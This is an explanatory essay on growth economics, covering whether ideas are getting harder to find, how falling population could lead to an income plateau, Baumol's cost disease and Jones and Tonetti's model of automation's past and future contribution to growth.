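A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage improvement should be the standard for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. Adding 100 transistors to a chip that holds 1,000 is a 10 percent improvement, but adding them to a chip that holds a billion is negligible. Measured by absolute gains, chip research has become far more productive.

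The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives the yearly gain in technology as R^λ × A^(1−β). Over time, a fixed number of researchers produces larger absolute gains if β is below 1, the same gains if it is exactly 1, and smaller gains if it is above 1. With β at 3, research effort must rise with the square of technology to keep absolute gains constant. US TFP has followed an additive path since 1947 and nearly tripled by 2019, which would have required research effort to rise about eightfold.

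The decline could also have institutional causes. Bui raises the possibilities that companies do research mainly to block competitors with patents, that regulators demand more expensive trials, and that governments neglect basic science. These causes would be easier to reverse than a shortage of good ideas. Drug regulation may explain part of the decline in medicine, but it has little to do with transistors, so a single institutional failure is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

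### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied the question using citation data on 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They used an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and low if they cite both.

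If six later papers cite a new paper but not its sources, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, the new paper's disruption score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Park and colleagues found that the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, even though many more scientists were publishing.

Part of this decline may come from gaps in the data. Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest disruptiveness score, because the database can't show later papers citing the same sources. Such records are more common among older papers, which the databases cover less completely. Holst and colleagues concluded that the fall in the number of these records explains the reported decline. Park and colleagues replied that disruptiveness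 still declines when they exclude these records.

Petersen and colleagues (2024) identified another problem. Authors now list more references than they used to, so they are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. If two of the six authors in the example had added one of the older sources to a longer list, the index would have fallen from 0.4 to zero without any change in the paper's importance.

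The dispute matters less for growth than its publicity suggests. Citation patterns can't measure how much an idea raises output, and a paper that confirms and extends earlier work may be very valuable. Even if Park and colleagues are right, the index doesn't provide an estimate of β. The evidence on crops, chips and aggregate TFP does not depend on the index.

### Can old ideas combine forever?

In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that new ideas often come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Among *n* ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas form 45 pairs and 1,000 ideas form 499,500. Because untried combinations accumulate much faster than ideas do, researchers should never run out of them. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth is people's ability to turn these combinations into usable ideas.

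His argument is compatible with falling research productivity, because someone has to test the combinations. Suppose each researcher can test 100 a year and one in 1,000 works. A thousand researchers then find 100 useful ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. That adds 10 percent to a stock of 1,000 ideas but only 1 percent to a stock of 10,000. This corresponds to a β of 1 in the idea production function, which means technology in the long run grows at the same rate as the number of researchers.

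The measured β of about 3 is worse than that, so either fewer attempts succeed as technology advances or each success adds less. Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of research as a random search suggests why. If a result is useful only when it beats the best so far, the chance that the next attempt is useful is 1 in 101 after 100 attempts and 1 in 1,001 after 1,000. Finding a combination that beats existing technology can therefore get harder even when many combinations remain untried.

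### Slower growth without a fixed ceiling

Semi-endogenous growth models set no particular maximum growth rate. With β at 3 and λ at 1, technology grows a third as fast as research effort, however fast effort grows. Effort growth of 1 percent a year supports 0.33 percent growth in technology, and effort growth of 6 percent supports 2 percent.

Even if new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers stops growing, income need not plateau. Suppose technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year, the number of researchers then stays constant, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, is 3. After *t* years, technology is (1 + 0.03t)^(1/3) times its starting level. Annual growth falls to 0.4 percent after 50 years and 0.25 percent after 100. Technology doubles after about 233 years and triples after about 867. It eventually passes any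 given level, but so slowly that people living through it would struggle to distinguish it from a plateau. If β is 1, technology grows by the same amount each year and doubles in 100 years.

A one-time increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily. Suppose λ is 1 and a country's technology is growing 1 percent a year. Doubling the number of researchers raises that rate to 2 percent. Jones calculates that growth is halfway back to 1 percent after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2, as it is for chips. With β at 3, technology ends up 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and its growth rate returns to 1 percent.

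If β is 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, to keep technology growing at 1 percent a year. More schooling and a larger share of people in research can supply that growth for a time. Population growth can supply some of it for longer, and machines that do research might supply much more.

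## What happens to growth when schooling and population stop rising?

In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth depends on population growth, but Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only around 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, more employment, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, and none of these can rise forever.

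### Where American growth since 1950 came from

Jones starts from an extended version of the growth accounting equation, where *y* is income per person:

y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × A × M × h × ℓ × (1 − s)

A is the stock of ideas, *h* is skill per worker, ℓ is the share of the population with jobs, and *s* is the share of workers who do research, so 1 − s is the share who make goods. M measures how well the economy allocates workers and machines, and equals 1 when all of them are where they produce most.

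In the long run, A is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power γ, where γ = λσ/β from the idea production function. Jones sets γ at one third, which corresponds to a β of 3.

| Source of growth | Basis of the estimate | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | The ratio has stayed steady | 0 |
| Schooling | Almost one more year per decade, each worth 5 to 7 percent of output per worker | 0.5 |
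| Employment | Share of people with jobs rose from about 55 to 62 percent | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | Weaker barriers to women and Black Americans | 0.3 |
| Rising share of people in research | What remains | 0.7 |
| Population growth | One third of labour force growth of 1 percent | 0.3 |
| Total | | 2.0 |

The estimate for talent comes from a study of discrimination by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, including Jones. White men held 94 percent of the jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in the United States in 1960, and 60 percent by 2010. Another study found that the allocation of resources in American manufacturing got worse over time, although measurement error may explain at least two-thirds of the decline. Jones calls his figure uncertain.

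The last two sources are harder to separate. Ideas contributed about 1.0 points a year in total, and Jones splits this between population growth and the research share by assuming a value for γ. If γ were one half, each would contribute 0.5 points, and if γ were 1, population growth would explain all of it. Jones acknowledges that he has one number from which to estimate two unknowns.

Spending data give some independent support for a rising research share. Jones reports that American investment in research, software and entertainment products rose from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent about ninety years later. That is growth of about 2 percent a year, the same rate at which the research share must rise in his accounting. But the spending figure includes films and songs, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

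### Why each source levels off

Years of schooling can't rise forever because lifetimes are finite. Average education rose from about 7 years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s, but more recent cohorts seem to be getting slightly less. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and both shares have hardly changed since the 1990s.

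Better education could in principle sustain growth after years of schooling stop rising. In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, people's skills grow exponentially as long as they spend a fixed share of their time learning. This requires that a child whose parents have twice the skills learns twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that. The model also implies that countries with more education grow permanently faster and that growth accelerated as schooling rose during the twentieth century, but neither happened.

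The other limits are arithmetical. The share of people with jobs and the share of workers in research cannot exceed 100 percent. M cannot exceed 1, so it can add nothing more to growth once discrimination and other barriers are gone.

If schooling, employment and the allocation of talent stopped improving today, growth would be 1 percent a year on Jones's figures. If the research share also stopped rising, growth would drift down toward 0.33 percent, provided population kept growing by 1 percent a year. With β at 3, growth would be halfway to that rate, at 0.67 percent, after about 29 years. The slowdown would therefore take decades and be hard to recognise while it was happening.

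Growth in the number of researchers has already slowed in rich countries. In the United States, it fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these slower rates lasted, long-run growth would fall by about a third. When China and Russia are included, growth in the number of researchers slowed only from 3.2 percent a year before 2003 to 3.0 percent after. Jones doubts that Chinese research should count fully, because some of it went into catching up with existing technology.

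He also lists ways the accounting could be wrong. Workers may once have learned on the job what they now learn in school. In that case total training has not risen, and more schooling did not temporarily raise growth. This would help explain why growth was so steady for 150 years, but it would leave much of that growth unexplained.

### How a shrinking population leads to a plateau

The accounting assumes that population keeps growing. Jones (2020), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if it shrinks instead. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η, so that after *t* years it is R₀ × e^(−ηt). The idea production function becomes:

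growth rate of A = R₀^λ × e^(−ληt) × A^(−β)

The path of technology follows in four steps.

1. Let *g* be today's growth rate of technology and A₀ today's level. At t = 0 the equation gives g = R₀^λ × A₀^(−β), so R₀^λ equals g × A₀^β.
2. Multiply both sides by A^β. The left side is now the yearly change in A^β, divided by β. The right side is g × A₀^β × e^(−ληt), which no longer contains A.
3. Add up both sides from today to year *t*. The sum of e^(−ληt) over that time is (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη), so (A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg / (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).
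4. As *t* increases, e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero, and technology approaches a finite multiple of today's level:

A\*/A₀ = (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β)

With β at 3, λ at 1, and both *g* and η at 1 percent, βg/(λη) is 3. Technology would then never exceed about 1.59 times its present level (the cube root of 4), however long research continued. If capital grows in line with output and nothing else changes, income per person has the same limit.

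There is a plateau because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. A constant number of researchers would reach the same 1.59 after 100 years and then continue beyond it.

Romer's model, in which ideas do not get harder to find, also has a plateau when population shrinks. With β at zero, the multiple is e^(g/(λη)), or 2.7 in the same example. In Jones's own example, income starts out growing 2 percent a year, and the multiple is 1.9 with β at 3 and 7.4 with β at zero. That starting rate is high, since in his growth accounting he attributes only about 1 percentage point of American growth to ideas.

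The next table applies the formula to different rates of change in the number of researchers.

| Change in researchers per year | After 100 years | After 300 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 0.5 percent | 1.70 | 2.80 | None |
| Constant | 1.59 | 2.15 | None |
| Down 0.5 percent | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.91 |
| Down 1 percent | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

*Technology as a multiple of today's level, with β at 3, λ at 1 and initial growth of 1 percent a year.*

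GDP per capita reaches a plateau only if population declines forever. If population fell for two centuries and then settled at a billion people, technology would keep improving very slowly, without limit. But whether population grows or shrinks makes little difference for the first century. Growth slows sharply in all four cases, because the number of researchers does not grow by the 3 percent a year that 1 percent growth in technology requires.

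A shrinking population leaves more machines per person, which could make the survivors richer. This happens in a model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, but the model assumes that machines never wear out. Jones points out that capital wears out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent, so capital per person still levels off. The result is a one-time gain in income per person. In Solow's model, if capital wears out by 5 percent a year and α is one third, switching from population growth of 1 percent a year to a decline of 1 percent eventually raises income per person by about 22 percent.

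### When will the world's population peak?

The latest United Nations projections, from July 2024, show world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion, then declining slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) dates the peak to 2084. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. UN budget cuts have delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, according to the newsletter *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

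In a paper called "Terra Incognita", Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) gives their peak as 9 billion people in *Global fertility may fall below replacement for the first time in 2026*. The UN's own low-fertility scenario is similar, with a peak of 8.9 billion in 2053 and a fall to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), a press release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

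| Projection | Peak year | Peak population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, main projection (2024) | 2084 | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | 2056 | 9 billion | – |
| UN, low-fertility scenario | 2053 | 8.9 billion | 7.0 billion |

The disagreement is mostly about fertility, the average number of children per woman. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 in countries where few people die young, and at slightly more in the world as a whole. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that world fertility has already fallen to about 2.2 or lower, which would put it below replacement for the first time. Population keeps growing for another thirty years because so many women are now of childbearing age.

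Two economists fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility has its own downward trend in 219 of them and is not levelling off in any. The economists conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behaviour then have large effects. If half of all women have one child fewer, for example, fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

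*New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces their guesses that fertility will settle at around 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe. With fertility at 1.5, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before. If generations are thirty years apart, population shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year, close to the rate in the worked example. China shrinks almost as fast in the UN's main projection, from 1.4 billion people in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

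Income growth could slow long before population peaks. World population growth averages only 0.4 percent a year until 2084 in the UN's main projection, and 0.3 percent until 2056 in the rival one. With γ at one third, these rates support long-run income growth of just over 0.1 percent a year, well below Jones's 0.3 percent.

### Could policy raise births?

Governments have had little success in raising fertility for long. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distinguish births in a given year from the number of children women have over their lives. A baby bonus can persuade couples to have a planned child sooner, which raises births that year and lowers them later. Lifetime births, which determine the size of the next generation, have not rebounded anywhere after falling to low levels. Kearney and Levine (2022), in *The Causes and Consequences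 of Declining US Fertility*, also conclude that incremental policies are unlikely to reverse the American decline, though more immigration could offset it. Immigration does not increase the world's population, but it can help growth everywhere if people move to places where they are more likely to become researchers.

Jones thinks there is a case for intervention, because parents don't take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone. In his model, parents have too few children and the population declines. A government that acts soon enough can restore permanent growth in both population and income. If it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the plateau.

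The idea production function suggests that delay matters because extra researchers add less to growth once it has slowed. When λ is 1, a 1 percent increase in researchers raises the growth rate of technology by about 1 percent of its current value. That adds 0.01 percentage points if technology is growing by 1 percent a year, but only 0.001 if growth has fallen to 0.1 percent, so there is little growth to gain from having more children. The trap depends on how people in the model weigh income against having descendants, so it is a possibility, not a forecast. Jones also notes that in some other models parents have more children than is best for society.

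Weil's *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (2026) finds that continued low fertility will probably lower American living standards, but only slightly and after a long delay. Raising fertility to replacement would lower them for several decades, because children need care and schooling long before they produce anything. Lee and Mason's *Is Low Fertility Really a Problem?* (2014) finds that, across 40 countries, fertility near replacement is best for living standards when the cost of supporting children and the elderly is included. When the cost of equipping a growing workforce is also included, consumption per person is highest with fertility below replacement. These studies are about ageing and capital, and their results are compatible with Jones's, in which the losses from having fewer researchers build up over centuries.

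### Untapped talent

The supply of researchers could grow for a long time without population growth. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India have more than a billion each. Many talented people in China and India never had the education to do research.

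If development triples the number of researchers, income per person eventually rises by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44. If the number of researchers rises sevenfold, the factor is 1.91. Jones calculates that if half of this effect arrives within a century, it adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth. China is already contributing to research. Between 2013 and 2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more of the most highly cited papers in science and engineering than any other university.

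Women are another large group of potential inventors. Judging by patents, they made up 4 percent of American inventors in 1976 and 12 percent in 2020. Jean-Félix Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year for a century. Alexander Bell and colleagues found that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors. Girls, and children from poor neighbourhoods, have less of this exposure even when their maths scores are as good as other children's.

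Rich countries could also put a larger share of their people into research. Technology grows by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. With a constant population, a tenfold increase in the share of people in research would sustain that growth for 77 years. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would do so for 58 years. The share could rise tenfold twice before it reached 10 to 20 percent. This assumes that later recruits would be as good as the first, which is unlikely, since the most able and motivated would probably join early. Still, it leaves room for about a century of growth near the rate that ideas have contributed since 1950.

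Adding researchers also raises the plateau without removing it. If the number of researchers immediately rose sevenfold and then shrank by 1 percent a year, technology would approach 2.8 times its present level instead of 1.59 times.

### Does growth follow population at all?

The data on individual countries seem to contradict the theory. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared birth rates with later growth across countries and across 722 US local labour markets. One fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent higher GDP per working-age adult in 2020, according to the NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). It was also associated with TFP growth about half a percentage point a year faster over thirty years. Lower birth rates had no significant relationship with total GDP, so fewer workers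 seem to have produced about as much.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by developing machines that replace them. Countries with lower birth rates had more patents in areas such as automation, and high-tech goods made up a larger share of their exports. Because these countries also differ from others in other ways, the researchers used deaths in the Second World War as a separate test. They concluded that the results come from having fewer young people, not fewer people overall.

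The economics blog Noahpinion objects that fewer people also means fewer customers, which weakens the incentive to invent. It cites earlier work, co-written by Acemoglu, in which drug companies innovated more when their markets grew. The finding on total GDP partly answers this objection, because the size of a market depends on people's combined spending rather than their number.

The study is strong evidence against the view that a country with few births must become poorer per worker. It is much weaker evidence about Jones's theory, which applies to all the countries that create ideas taken together, so comparisons between countries cannot show what would happen if all their populations shrank at once. The theory is also difficult to test directly because, by Jones's own accounting, population growth explains only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of American growth, and changes in schooling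 or research spending can easily hide an effect of that size for decades.

If firms can replace scarce young workers with machines, they may also be able to replace scarce researchers. Jones lists AI as the most uncertain of the forces that could offset a shrinking population, and the one with the greatest potential. If machines could do research themselves, research effort could grow even as the population fell, and falling birth rates would no longer lead to the plateau in his model.

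## Do the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back the whole economy?

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet growth in the richest countries has stayed at about 2 percent a year or less. One explanation is that almost everything people buy still requires some work that machines do badly. As the work machines do well gets cheaper, the remaining work takes up more of people's time and money, and its slow improvement holds down overall growth. Whether this limits growth in the long run depends on how well one kind of work can replace another, and on whether machines will eventually do all of it.

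### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in the 1960s, starting with the performing arts. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in 1800, so their output per hour has not changed. Their pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where output per hour did rise. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect economists call the cost disease.

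Suppose an economy has 100 workers who make goods or provide care, and people always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. At first a worker can produce one unit of either in a year, so 50 people do each job. Output per worker then grows by 2 percent a year in goods but stays constant in care.

| Year | Output per goods worker | Workers in goods | Workers in care | Units of each produced | Growth that year |
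|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 percent |
| 35 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 0.7 percent |
| 70 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0.4 percent |
| 105 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 0.2 percent |

Suppose an economy has 100 workers producing goods and care, which people always consume in equal amounts. Each care worker provides one unit of care, while output per goods worker rises 2 percent a year. As goods become easier to make, workers move into care. Growth equals 2 percent multiplied by the share of workers still making goods, so it falls toward zero. Income approaches a plateau at 100 units of each, twice the starting level, because 100 workers could not provide more than 100 units of care even if goods were free. If care productivity also rose by 0.5 percent a year, there would be no plateau, but growth would fall toward 0.5 percent.

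William Nordhaus tested Baumol's account in a 2008 paper with data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. As Baumol had predicted, relative prices rose in industries with slow productivity growth. Their real output fell relative to that of other industries, so buyers did respond to prices, unlike the people in the example. But these industries still took a growing share of the economy, which lowered overall productivity growth. The effect has been modest so far. Vollrath estimates that the shift to services since 2000 has lowered growth by 0.2 percentage points a year.

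### Why one slow task can bound output

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far buyers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. Suppose σ is 0.5 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. Firms use about 5 percent more computing per worker, but they spend about 5 percent less on it relative to wages because the price fell by more than use rose. If σ is above 1, use rises by more than the price falls, and the cheaper input takes a larger share of spending. In the example of goods and care, σ is zero.

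The standard equation for combining tasks into total output is:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and the α's are weights that add up to one. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1, so for two equally important tasks 1/Y = 0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂. If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 1, output is 1. If Y₁ rises to 10, 1/Y is 0.05 + 0.5 and output is 1.82. If Y₁ becomes infinite, its term vanishes and output is 2. The exponent is negative whenever σ is below 1, so increasing one task can at most shrink its term to zero. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the increasing task's term grows without limit.

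| σ | First task × 10 | First task × 1,000 | First task infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

*Total output when one of two equally important tasks improves and the other stays at 1.*

With σ at 0.3, a tenfold improvement already brings nearly all the possible gain. A further hundredfold improvement adds almost nothing.

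Economists call the tasks that stay slow "weak links." The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that he named his theory after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals turned brittle in the cold, and their failure destroyed the whole shuttle in 1986.

Weak links are scarce, so they tend to earn high returns. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, because they do much besides reading scans. Benjamin Jones also argues, in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers under some conditions.

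### What infinitely productive software would add

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this equation to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. The answer depends only on σ and the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, *s*.

1. Sort all tasks into two groups, those that machines take over (Y₁) and those that stay as they are (Y₂).
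2. In competitive markets, each group's share of GDP equals its term in the equation divided by the left side. So α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) equals (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ).
3. Let Y₁ become infinite. Its term falls to zero, and the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ).
4. Raise both sides to the power σ/(σ−1), and divide by Y:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent.

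About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour. Suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, so that *s* is one third. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity at all cognitive work would raise GDP by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 19 percent. (The paper prints 1.18.)

| σ | Software (2 percent of GDP) | Cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
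|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 percent | 14 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent |

*Rise in GDP if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks.*

Automating software raises income only slightly at any plausible σ, but the effect of automating cognitive work ranges from a minor gain to a tripling of income, depending on σ.

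The formula also holds all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what the displaced workers would do next. Suppose GDP divides equally between cognitive work, physical work and capital, and σ is 0.3. If the former office workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. If the capital stock then grew in line with output, as it does in Solow's model, GDP would reach about 2.7 times its original level. Most office workers would do physical jobs less well than that, so the real gains would be smaller. But the 19 percent figure assumes that nobody changes jobs or adds capital, so it is not a forecast.

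### How economists estimate the elasticity

Economists mostly estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, by observing how firms or industries change their mix of the two as wages and machine prices change. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that puts the average estimate at 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young between 0.4 and 0.5. When labour gets more expensive, firms also hand some tasks over to machines, which raises the measured elasticity between capital and labour. The elasticity between tasks leaves out that switch, so it should be lower. Jones and Tonetti use this argument to set it at 0.3.

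The argument is sound, but all the estimates come from ordinary price changes. Nobody has seen what firms do when a third of their work becomes a thousand times cheaper. The equation assumes that σ stays the same however extreme the change, but over decades firms might redesign their products to use much more of whatever had become cheap.

Computers' share of income in American private business rose only from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1, because if σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

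The direction of the change supports them, but its size is weak evidence about σ. Suppose computing became 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other inputs from 2000 to 2023. If σ were 0.3 and computers had taken over no new tasks, their share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.8 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.85. Jones and Tonetti can explain the difference because computers also took over more tasks in their model, which raised computers' share. So the falling share is consistent with a σ of 0.3 and much automation, or with a much higher σ and little automation.

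### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti's main historical question is how much American growth came from machines taking over human tasks. In their model, a firm can use either machines or workers for each task and picks whichever is cheaper. It switches to machines at the moment when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task then improves at the speed of machines instead of the speed of people. This leads to their central equation:

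TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Baseline productivity growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any productivity growth from other sources. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put it at about −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying capital's share by that gap and adding the baseline gives the measured TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year.

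They work out the baseline in three steps.

1. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Part of this growth came from workers crowding into fewer tasks as machines took over the others. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, the crowding adds x/(1 − σ). With *x* at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points.
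3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1.

The second step assumes that the tasks machines take over require at least as much labour as the average remaining task. The authors justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that long calculations are hard for people and easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking or recognising objects. Because newly automated tasks may require much more labour than average, −0.1 is an upper limit for the baseline and 3.6 is a lower limit for the machines' lead.

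A baseline near zero can be right even though Americans now know much more, because official TFP figures already exclude the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, a college graduate today would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. With σ at 0.3, the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Further improvement would have added almost nothing to growth. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a loss of 87 percent.

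| Sector | Period | TFP growth | Human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 percent |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 percent |
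| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 percent |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 percent |

*Rates in percent a year, and the machines' lead in percentage points a year.*

The loss is largest for private business partly because the thought experiment stops automation there in 1950, rather than in 1987 as in most other sectors, so the machines' share has more time to shrink.

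The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if they had been confined to their old tasks. Jones and Tonetti concede that engineers would have had less reason to improve them, so the true loss might differ. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar they gave that February, puts automation's contribution at "around half". The 87 percent figure comes from the March 2026 version, whose title page still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

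### Automation data from a language model

No statistical agency publishes the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that uses a language model to search for sources and write reports. They used it to list 100 to 150 tasks essential to each sector, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that the sector already needed in 1950. The model then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, and the researchers averaged the estimates, giving each task equal weight. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

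The main result depends heavily on these figures. If machines took over human tasks at half the reported rate, crowding would add only 1.2 points to growth in output per hour, and the baseline would be 1.1 percent a year. The machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Nearly all TFP growth would then have come from better workers or other sources rather than from handing tasks to faster-improving machines. Varying σ matters less. Without automation, 57 percent of growth would still be lost with σ at 0.1, and more than all of it with σ at 0.5.

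A language model could easily be wrong by a factor of two here. The answer depends on how finely it divides the work, because "management" could be one task or twenty, and each counts equally. The researchers also told it not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, which is reasonable but may fill the list with tasks that machines took over and so overstate the rate. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error. Until someone checks the estimates against historical records for a few industries, the 87 percent figure deserves little confidence, though the logic behind it does not depend on ChatGPT.

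### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the idea production function, with the β of 3 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up both. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas.

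The model's growth forecast depends on how fast machines improve. If AI continues past patterns, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady 2 percent growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, they improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

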